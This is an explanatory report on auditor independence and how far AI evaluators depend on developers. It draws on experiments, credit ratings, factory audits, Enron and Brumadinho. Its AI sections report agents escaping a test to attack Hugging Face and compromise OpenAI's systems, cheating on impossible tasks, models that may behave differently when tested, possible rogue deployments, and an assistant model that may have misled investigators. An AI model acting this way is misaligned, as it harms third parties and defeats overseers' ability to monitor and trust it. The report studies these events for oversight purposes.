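The central pool used money raised for the study, so the trial did not test a pool paid for by the parties being audited, as one funded by AI developers would be. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

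Laboratory markets let researchers change one rule at a time. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) varied who could hire and fire the auditor and directly measured how often auditors violated their independence. Violations were less common when investors, rather than managers, had this power. Who chooses the auditor therefore seems to matter in its own right, though investors in a laboratory can act together far more easily than the users of an AI model.

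### Experts who knew which side had hired them

Taking away the client's power to dismiss an auditor may not be enough to make the auditor impartial, because people can begin to favour a side as soon as they join it. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. The researchers offered them free training on two standard risk scales, then hired them to score the files of sex offenders for 100 dollars each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer gave them a 15-minute talk, posing as counsel for the prosecution to half and for the defence to the rest. All scored the same three main files.

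One of the scales, a checklist for psychopathy, runs from 0 to 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Across all possible pairings of one expert from each side, the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29 per cent. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 per cent. The differences between the two groups reached 0.85 standard deviations but were smaller on the other scale, which leaves less to the expert's judgement.

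Both groups earned the same fee whatever they concluded, so a difference in pay can't explain the gap, although some experts may have hoped for more work. Not everyone slanted their scores, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But few experts seem to have thought they were biased themselves. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, experts in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

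In real trials the gap could be wider, because lawyers choose their experts, who also decide which cases to take. Neal (2016) reports in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* that psychologists willing to work on death-penalty cases may support the penalty more strongly than those who decline, and that firm opponents may work selectively for the defence. A developer choosing among several AI evaluators could also end up with a sympathetic one without pressuring any of them.

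Later experiments have given mixed results. McAuliff and Arter (2016), whose study Palo Alto University summarises, asked 100 specialists to review a police interview with a child. Which side had hired them affected the points they planned to stress in court, but only when the interview had no glaring faults. It did not significantly change how accurate they thought the child was.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found something similar with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, who read an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly by whether the court, the defence or the alleged victim's lawyers had hired them. But those working for the defence selected more of the evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyers, a difference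 of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. A structured method that intelligence analysts use to weigh rival explanations did not help.

The result for the ratings fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers had originally planned for 206 participants, so they may have missed a real effect. They also describe two earlier teams that used the same case and the same letters from lawyers, but only one of the teams produced the bias. Murrie and colleagues' large effect is therefore probably not a safe estimate for other tasks.

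In these two later studies, the hiring side had a clearer influence on the choice of evidence than on the final verdict. That could still matter a good deal in an AI audit, where the evaluator decides which tests to run and which results to put in the summary.

### What auditors believe in private

Moore and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The auditors had particular reason to be careful, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence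 and bias". But the clients were imaginary and nobody's career was at stake.

Two further experiments, each with 112 people who were not auditors, tested whether people know when their judgement is biased. The participants played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents who advised them on its value. Each agent also gave a private valuation, which only the experimenter saw, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had estimated. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's estimate.

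Agents on a flat fee were also biased. The private valuations did not differ significantly by whether agents earned a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business. If this holds for real auditors, a flat fee from a pool will not make them impartial. But only 56 of the participants were agents, divided among six combinations of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

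Pay did seem to affect what the agents told their clients. More than half of those hoping for future business urged the client to take a more extreme position, compared with just over a quarter of those on a flat fee. In the other experiment, all the agents earned a flat fee, and getting to know the client did not significantly change their private valuations. The sellers' agents still valued the company at 16.5 million and the buyers' agents at 11.3 million.

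These findings are easier to reconcile with the large improvement in Gujarat if many auditors there were fabricating results. An auditor who writes down a reading he never took knows it is false, and the prospect of a back-check can persuade him to take a real one. The accountants and psychologists had to interpret ambiguous material, and many probably believed their own conclusions. Changing the paymaster and adding back-checks should therefore do more to stop invented or suppressed results than to correct slanted interpretations.

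### From factories to AI models

AI evaluators both measure and interpret. For instance, they may count how often a model completes a cyberattack and then have to judge whether the result means the model is dangerous.

Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine language models assist a human auditor on a financial audit. Each model estimated a figure from the client's documents, then received a message that disputed the estimate but gave no new evidence. In 6,480 trials, no model gave way significantly when the client's finance chief asked for a lower figure. When he also hinted at a job for the human auditor, most of the models referred the matter to someone more senior in the audit firm.

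Human auditors have often done worse in similar experiments. But each of Wang's cases had one figure that the documents supported, and the client made only one, rather clumsy attempt. Someone also has to choose the AI auditor, write its instructions and decide what to do with its report, and that person may still depend on the client.

In AI safety tests, such choices can largely determine the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might lead another to misbehave, and other models score the outcome from 1 to 10. They measured "reward hacking", which here meant cheating on impossible coding tasks. They changed what the auditing model was given while keeping the model under test the same. In one pairing of models, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model received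 records of how the other had behaved in earlier tests. In another, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditing model received real software to draw on.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reach a similar conclusion about tests for demographic bias. After sending 40,726 requests to five models, they write that verdicts "reflect audit construction more than demographic bias".

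The colleges in Gujarat could expose a false reading because they measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment. If two AI evaluators disagree, each can blame the other's test set-up. An evaluator who wants to please a developer might only need to choose one reasonable set-up over another. Back-checks could still work if both evaluators had to use the same version of the model and a set-up fixed in advance, but they would catch invented results more easily than a badly chosen test.

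Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories time to switch on their filters, much as the SS had time to prepare Theresienstadt. The back-checks were unannounced. An AI model is harder to surprise because it may recognise a test and behave differently. The auditors in Gujarat returned every season, but AI companies may demand very fast results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

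There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat trial on them, but a version of Murrie and colleagues' experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give AI evaluators identical test records, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that a public body had, and compare their conclusions. This would measure the effect of working for the developer, but not of needing its permission.

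None of these experiments isolated the effect of relying on the audited party for access, which was the ICRC's main problem in Germany. In Gujarat, about three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, even though a factory that refused risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. AI developers still decide who gets access to their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Anyone who wanted to assign evaluators at random would first need the power to make a developer admit one it had not chosen.

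## What records from finance, factories and dams show

Outside experiments, companies usually choose their own auditors, so a lenient report may be due to that choice rather than to the fee. The most useful studies of real monitors reduce this selection effect by comparing reports on the same bond or the same factory under different arrangements.

### Who paid for the rating

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

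When Moody's charged bond issuers and S&P did not, S&P rated the same bonds lower on average than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy or safer companies can't easily explain the rise, because either should have raised Moody's ratings too.

Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full step, such as from A to AA. The better rating saved the issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or 51,000 dollars a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers would probably pay high fees or had more to gain from a good rating. If S&P had relaxed its standards across the board in 1974, other issuers' ratings would have risen too.

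The result agrees with that of the Gujarat trial, though the distortion looks much milder. One likely reason is that any investor could compare S&P's rating with Moody's, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could invent a reading and nobody else would take one to check it.

S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying, so a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong. Default rates offer a way to check. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with their rating agency had better ratings than comparable companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest, and the longer the relationship, the less closely the bonds' yields followed the ratings. An honest company that had stayed with one agency for years presumably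 had its bonds discounted too.

Mählmann's finding is harder to reconcile with the laboratory work of Moore and colleagues, in which getting to know a client did not significantly change an adviser's private valuation. But those advisers had known their clients only briefly. A company that deals with an agency for ten years can also learn which figures the agency looks at and arrange them accordingly, which would raise its rating even if the analysts felt no loyalty.

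Charging investors instead can also create a conflict of interest. Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, does this, and Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so they would like high-yield bonds to have good ratings, and an agency that depends on their fees has a reason to provide them. In Mayhew and Pike's laboratory market, putting investors in charge made auditors more independent, but those investors had no such reason to want a flattering report. A government that paid for AI evaluations might have such a reason if, for example, it had already built a public service on the model.

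A rating agency's owners can also influence its ratings. After Moody's became a listed company in 2000, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 per cent of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compared its ratings with S&P's and found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The gap grew with the size and length of the investment. Both agencies charged issuers by then, so the usual conflict over fees cannot account for the difference.

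The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a think-tank paper, argues that having issuers pay for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the ratings still contained information, but not that they were set at the right level. Ratings can rank securities correctly and still understate the risk of all of them, which would lead investors who rely on them to take on more risk than they realise.

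### Who paid for the factory inspection

Large clothing and electronics brands hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers obey rules on matters such as wages, child labour and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, using the records of one of the largest social auditing firms, which asked not to be named. The study compared each factory with itself across several audits, so lasting differences between factories could not produce the results.

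The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors recorded about 0.6 fewer violations, or 8 per cent. Several factors unrelated to money were associated with differences of a similar size.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Factory or agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
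| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |

By these figures, sending an auditor with four or five more training courses would roughly offset the effect of letting the factory pay. Auditors with more years of service also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the last. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Short and colleagues can't say why mixed teams recorded more violations than all-male ones. Their interviews suggest it may be because most of the workers were women and spoke more openly to other women.

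Payment had a much smaller effect in these audits than the Gujarat results might suggest, perhaps because the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The brand was also usually the party that wanted the report, so a factory that paid had little power to replace an auditor it disliked. In Gujarat, the factory both chose and paid its auditor. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things in different industries, but it fits the idea that the power to choose an auditor does more harm than payment alone.

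The familiarity result agrees with Mählmann's and supports the case for rotating individual auditors. Surprisingly, unannounced audits yielded only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Factories usually had several weeks' notice of an announced audit, enough time to unlock a fire exit or send underage workers home. Perhaps the problems a factory can hide in that time make up a small part of the count. Unannounced audits may still be useful, because a locked fire exit and a missing first-aid kit each count as one violation, so the count doesn't reflect how serious the violations are.

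The study also lacked back-checks, so it measured only how many violations auditors wrote down. Each factory's recorded violations fell from one audit to the next, by almost one between the first and the second. The factories may have fixed problems or learned what to hide. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and Short and colleagues found no sign that managers' attitudes or past violations determined who paid. But they accept that something they didn't measure could explain the differences, and they call for randomised trials.

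The records also show how much harm can follow a false report. In 2012, social auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later it burned down, killing hundreds of workers. Some were trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited.

### Company accounts before and after Enron

The evidence on company auditors is more divided. From 2001, American companies had to disclose how much they paid their auditors for the audit and how much for other services, such as consulting. Many reformers expected the consulting fees to make auditors lenient. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested this in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* on financially distressed companies, whose auditors had to decide whether to issue a "going-concern" opinion, a public warning that the client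 may not survive the coming year. Clients dread this warning because it may scare lenders and suppliers.

They found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to give the warning and its consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They concluded that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed what an auditor could gain by pleasing the client.

This conflicts with the simple view that more money buys more leniency, but less so with the theory of collusion. A client close to bankruptcy can't promise many years of future fees, so its auditor has little to gain by keeping quiet. If the client fails, angry investors will soon ask why nobody warned them. One would therefore expect auditors to be most honest in going-concern opinions. A healthy client with aggressive accounts is much more tempting, and its auditor can hope that nobody will look closely for years.

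The study could not compare client-paid auditors with any other kind, either, because the companies being audited paid every auditor in the sample. The researchers could only ask whether larger payments were associated with softer opinions. Companies also chose how much consulting to buy. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) instead tested whether companies that bought more services from their auditors later had to correct their accounts more often. Companies that bought more of some miscellaneous services did, but those that bought more tax advice made fewer corrections, possibly because an auditor who handles a company's taxes learns more about the company.

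Most people who distrust company auditors have Arthur Andersen's work for Enron in mind. In 2000 Andersen earned about 25 million dollars from Enron for the audit and 27 million for other work. In February 2001 senior partners met to discuss whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. They noted that fees from Enron might one day reach 100 million dollars a year, and decided to keep it. That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly 600 million dollars, and in December it went bankrupt.

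Enron's fees of 52 million dollars made up just over half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about 9.3 billion. On DeAngelo's theory, the risk of losing the other 99 per cent should have kept Andersen honest. It didn't, perhaps because the partners on the account had more to lose than the firm did if Enron left.

In October 2001, as the US stock-market regulator began asking questions, Andersen's Enron team started shredding documents and deleting emails on a large scale. It stopped in November, after a subpoena arrived. Andersen admitted the destruction in January 2002. The government charged the firm with obstructing justice in March, a jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had given up auditing listed companies, of which it had audited about 2,300. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because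 the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

No other auditor has lost its position so quickly, but it's unclear whether lost trust was the cause. A convicted firm could not go on auditing listed companies, so after the charge in March a client had a practical reason to leave even if it still trusted Andersen. Several large clients, including Merck and Delta Air Lines, had left before the charge, which suggests that reputation mattered too. Chaney and Philipich (2002) report in *Shredded Reputation* that shares in Andersen's other clients fell in the days after it admitted the shredding, as if investors had begun to doubt those companies' accounts as well. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) replied in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* that other news in the same days, especially in industries where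 Andersen had many clients, could account for the fall.

Earlier scandals had done Andersen little visible harm. In June 2001 it paid a seven-million-dollar penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than a billion dollars, but most of Andersen's clients stayed. Damage to its reputation hurt Andersen's business only very late, and only in combination with a prosecution.

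Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Until then accountants had largely policed themselves, with the big firms reviewing one another's work. The act created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect and discipline audit firms, funded by a levy on listed companies. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. Independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor checks, now had to choose the auditor and set its fee, but the company still paid it. Congress evidently decided that checking auditors and taking the choice away from managers would do enough without changing who paid. The Gujarat trial does not settle whether that was right.

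### The dam at Brumadinho

Mines store their wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. On 25 January 2019 one of these dams collapsed at an iron mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale, near the town of Brumadinho. The collapse killed 270 people and two unborn babies. Vale had hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD, whose Brazilian subsidiary had certified the dam as stable four months earlier.

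Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, the strength of the material divided by the load on it. A dam at 1.0 is about to fail, and one at 1.3 is 30 per cent stronger than its load requires. In May 2018 an engineer at the subsidiary wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably miss the minimum of 1.3. He added that, strictly speaking, they could not then sign the certificate, and the mine would have to stop work at once. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they were going to sign. The factor in the study was 1.09, and TÜV SÜD signed the certificate. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD's staff used new and faulty methods of calculation to declare the dam safe.

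Brazilian prosecutors allege that another firm, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam in 2018 and that Vale replaced it with TÜV SÜD. If so, Vale shopped for the opinion it wanted, as theorists of rating agencies predict clients will. The US stock-market regulator sued Vale in 2022, accusing it of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent certificates, and Vale settled the next year for $55.9 million. The engineers had been studying the danger of liquefaction, in which loose, wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows, and a panel of experts appointed by Vale concluded that this was how the dam failed.

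TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the company believes its Brazilian subsidiary and Vale complied with the laws and standards of the time. TÜV SÜD no longer inspects dams.

Nearly eight years after the collapse, the courts have settled very little about the certificate:

- In Brazil, the criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in February 2026, and the hearings will run into 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). In April the Superior Court of Justice reinstated the case against Vale's former chief executive, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence, as Agência Brasil (2026) reported. Three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale have asked the same court to throw out the whole prosecution, according to Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*.
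- In Germany, Munich prosecutors have investigated a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent killing. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* (2026), a statement from a human rights group that supports the victims, complains that they have still not decided whether to charge him and that time runs out in January 2029.
- In a civil case, also in Munich, about 1,500 people are asking TÜV SÜD for some 600 million euros. The court is considering whether the German parent company answers for what happened in Brazil. When hearings resumed in December 2026 it was still waiting for technical reports, according to the news agency KNA (2026), in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*.

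What the engineers believed is unresolved, and it matters for choosing a safeguard as well as for judging their guilt. If they knew the dam was unsafe, the case resembles the fabricated readings in Gujarat, and a second engineer with the same data might have deterred them. If they had persuaded themselves that 1.09 was good enough, as Moore and colleagues would expect, a stiffer penalty would have done little. It is hard to think of a much stiffer penalty than having certified a dam that kills hundreds of people within months, and that prospect did not stop them from signing.

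The claimants say that a refusal would have saved lives. *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement from their law firm, Pogust Goodhead, argues that without the certificate there would have been evacuations, restrictions on the mine and public warnings. That is plausible, since the engineer also assumed in the email that the mine would have to stop. But if the prosecutors are right about Tractebel, one firm had already refused, and the only result was that Vale found another. A refusal protects people only if the company can't go elsewhere or if the people at risk hear about it, as the ICRC's Commission for Political Prisoners understood in 1935.

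### What the disasters leave out

Enron and Brumadinho are poor evidence of how often payment corrupts a monitor, even though both cases are vivid and investigators have read thousands of private emails about them. Suppose a country has 1,000 dams, and the owners pay the inspectors of 900 while the state pays for the other 100. If nine dams in the first group and one in the second collapse, the collapse rate is 1% in both groups, so who paid the inspectors made no difference. A researcher who studied only the ten collapsed dams would see that owners had paid the inspectors of nine, and could wrongly blame the payment.

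Hindsight adds to the problem. The engineer's email of May 2018 is chilling because we know the dam later collapsed. Engineers may well write similar emails about dams that stand for another fifty years, but nobody has a reason to publish them.

Studying only disasters can also make monitors look better than they are. A dam with a false certificate may hold because the rain was light. Its inspector was as lenient as the one whose dam collapsed, but he will never appear in a court file. The same is true of auditors of companies that later earned the profits they had falsely reported.

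The next certification of other Brazilian dams gives a rough idea of how much this hides. Owners had to renew their certificates in March 2019, two months after Brumadinho, when every inspector knew he could go to prison. More than fifty tailings dams did not get a valid declaration of stability, and the mining regulator ordered their owners to stop adding waste. The dams could hardly have changed much in so short a time. Either inspectors had previously passed dams they doubted, or they were now failing sound dams out of fear, and most likely some did each.

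## Who pays, supplies and admits AI evaluators today

Unlike Vale, which needed an engineer's signature to keep its mine open, AI developers have seldom needed anyone's signature to release a model. Until now, they have mostly admitted evaluators by choice. Six large American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

### Donations, fees and taxes

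METR relies on donations. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people, charges its clients market rates, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), takes both donations and fees, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department.

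| Evaluator | What developers provide | Control over publication | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Model access and free tokens | Developers can usually redact non-public information | Takes no money from developers or their employees; discloses the conflicts it cannot remove |
| Apollo Research | Fees and model access | Apollo redacts sensitive material; its norms do not mention clients' rights | No fee that depends on the result; no other grants or investments from clients; staff with a financial interest step aside |
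| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects | Epoch looks for full editorial independence when it chooses clients | Discloses industry sponsorship and access to data |
| AISI | Model access | AISI publishes selected results, without proprietary or security-sensitive details | Civil service rules on declaring interests |

In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from employees of AI developers, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any gift made by developers' employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around 71 million dollars raised in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse these gifts.

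Apollo wants evaluation to become an industry like older ones, in which clients pay properly for the work. Its ban on success fees is sensible, but the hope of another contract could influence an evaluator in much the same way. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its results, though this protects readers only from a slant that Apollo notices.

Epoch charges developers at least as much as an industry consultant would and spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects them to gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. The portfolio is diversified, but an accounting firm would not be allowed to own shares in the companies it audits.

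Commercial testers are closer to ordinary company auditors. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI. Much of Irregular's work has reached the public through its clients' system cards, and the clients decide what to include in them.

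### METR and the right to publish

METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took these tests for audits, but in a note posted by May 2024, METR said it should not "be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected its results to affect a release. OpenAI had not let it train GPT-4 further for particular tasks or test the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways.

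METR rejected the word "audit", though it could have made the organisation look more important. But the note also means that the public could not know whether METR had found anything worrying in those early models that the developers left out.

By 2026 METR could publish its reviews, but a developer could sometimes block them. That May it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report arguing that the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to the appendix of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto the whole review. Anthropic did neither, and METR hopes to remove the veto in future.

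METR's review was quite harsh. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent, so the survey could not distinguish a negligible chance from one of 49 per cent. Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic went back to them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question.

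METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion because its own tests and months of public use supported it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it removed that complaint from an updated version of the review. It published both versions, listed the differences and told readers to prefer the original. Readers might have suspected METR of giving in if they had seen only the updated version.

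METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, released the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the reasoning those models write out before they answer, and examine non-public evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company. When it released the public report, METR explained that the companies had no editorial control over it but had approved which of their non-public evidence it could include. A company could therefore keep some of METR's reasons out of the public report.

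METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This is unflattering to the developers, though a finding about four companies together embarrasses each of them less than the same finding about one.

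### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

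OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. One, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because perhaps a third of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. They had agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, or how the agents had later compromised OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

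OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, it invited them back twice, and the number of agents' transcripts they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300. Unlike the delegates at Theresienstadt, they could say what was missing and get much of it.

The evaluators took no payment, but in six days they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Donors could have covered that amount, which is small compared with the $71 million METR had just raised. OpenAI also raised the evaluators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safety filters that had got in the way of the analysis, which donors could not have done.

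The supplied model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators relied on it heavily because they had far too much material to read themselves. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

METR depends on good relationships with companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

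Even conscientious people who had refused payment felt pressure because they depended on developers for access. An evaluator would deserve less trust for hiding that pressure, even though hiding it would make them look more independent.

Some readers thought the arrangement disqualified the report. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one wrote that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and that nobody could call the result independent. The first claim overstates the published terms, which let OpenAI remove non-public information and suggest other changes. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they mark, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. But the reader also pointed out that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, a point essentially conceded in the footnote.

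### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on released and unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

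Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on the secrecy of the GPT-4 tests, because readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

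The access also let METR correct an impression that Anthropic had given. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

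In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published separately the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring wording.

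### The FrontierMath affair

Epoch's most damaging episode began with a contract it could not discuss. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that it had commissioned from dozens of mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch's paper on the benchmark did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until that day.

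In January 2025 someone complained in a LessWrong post that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. It had promised orally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

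Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10 per cent, less than half of OpenAI's figure. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, since it had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. But an organisation that OpenAI controlled would hardly have published such a low score.

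The evidence suggests that Epoch remained independent, though for a while it did not appear to be. The delay also harmed the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to help a developer prepare for a test, and affected anyone who read about the 25 per cent score in December without knowing who had paid for the benchmark.

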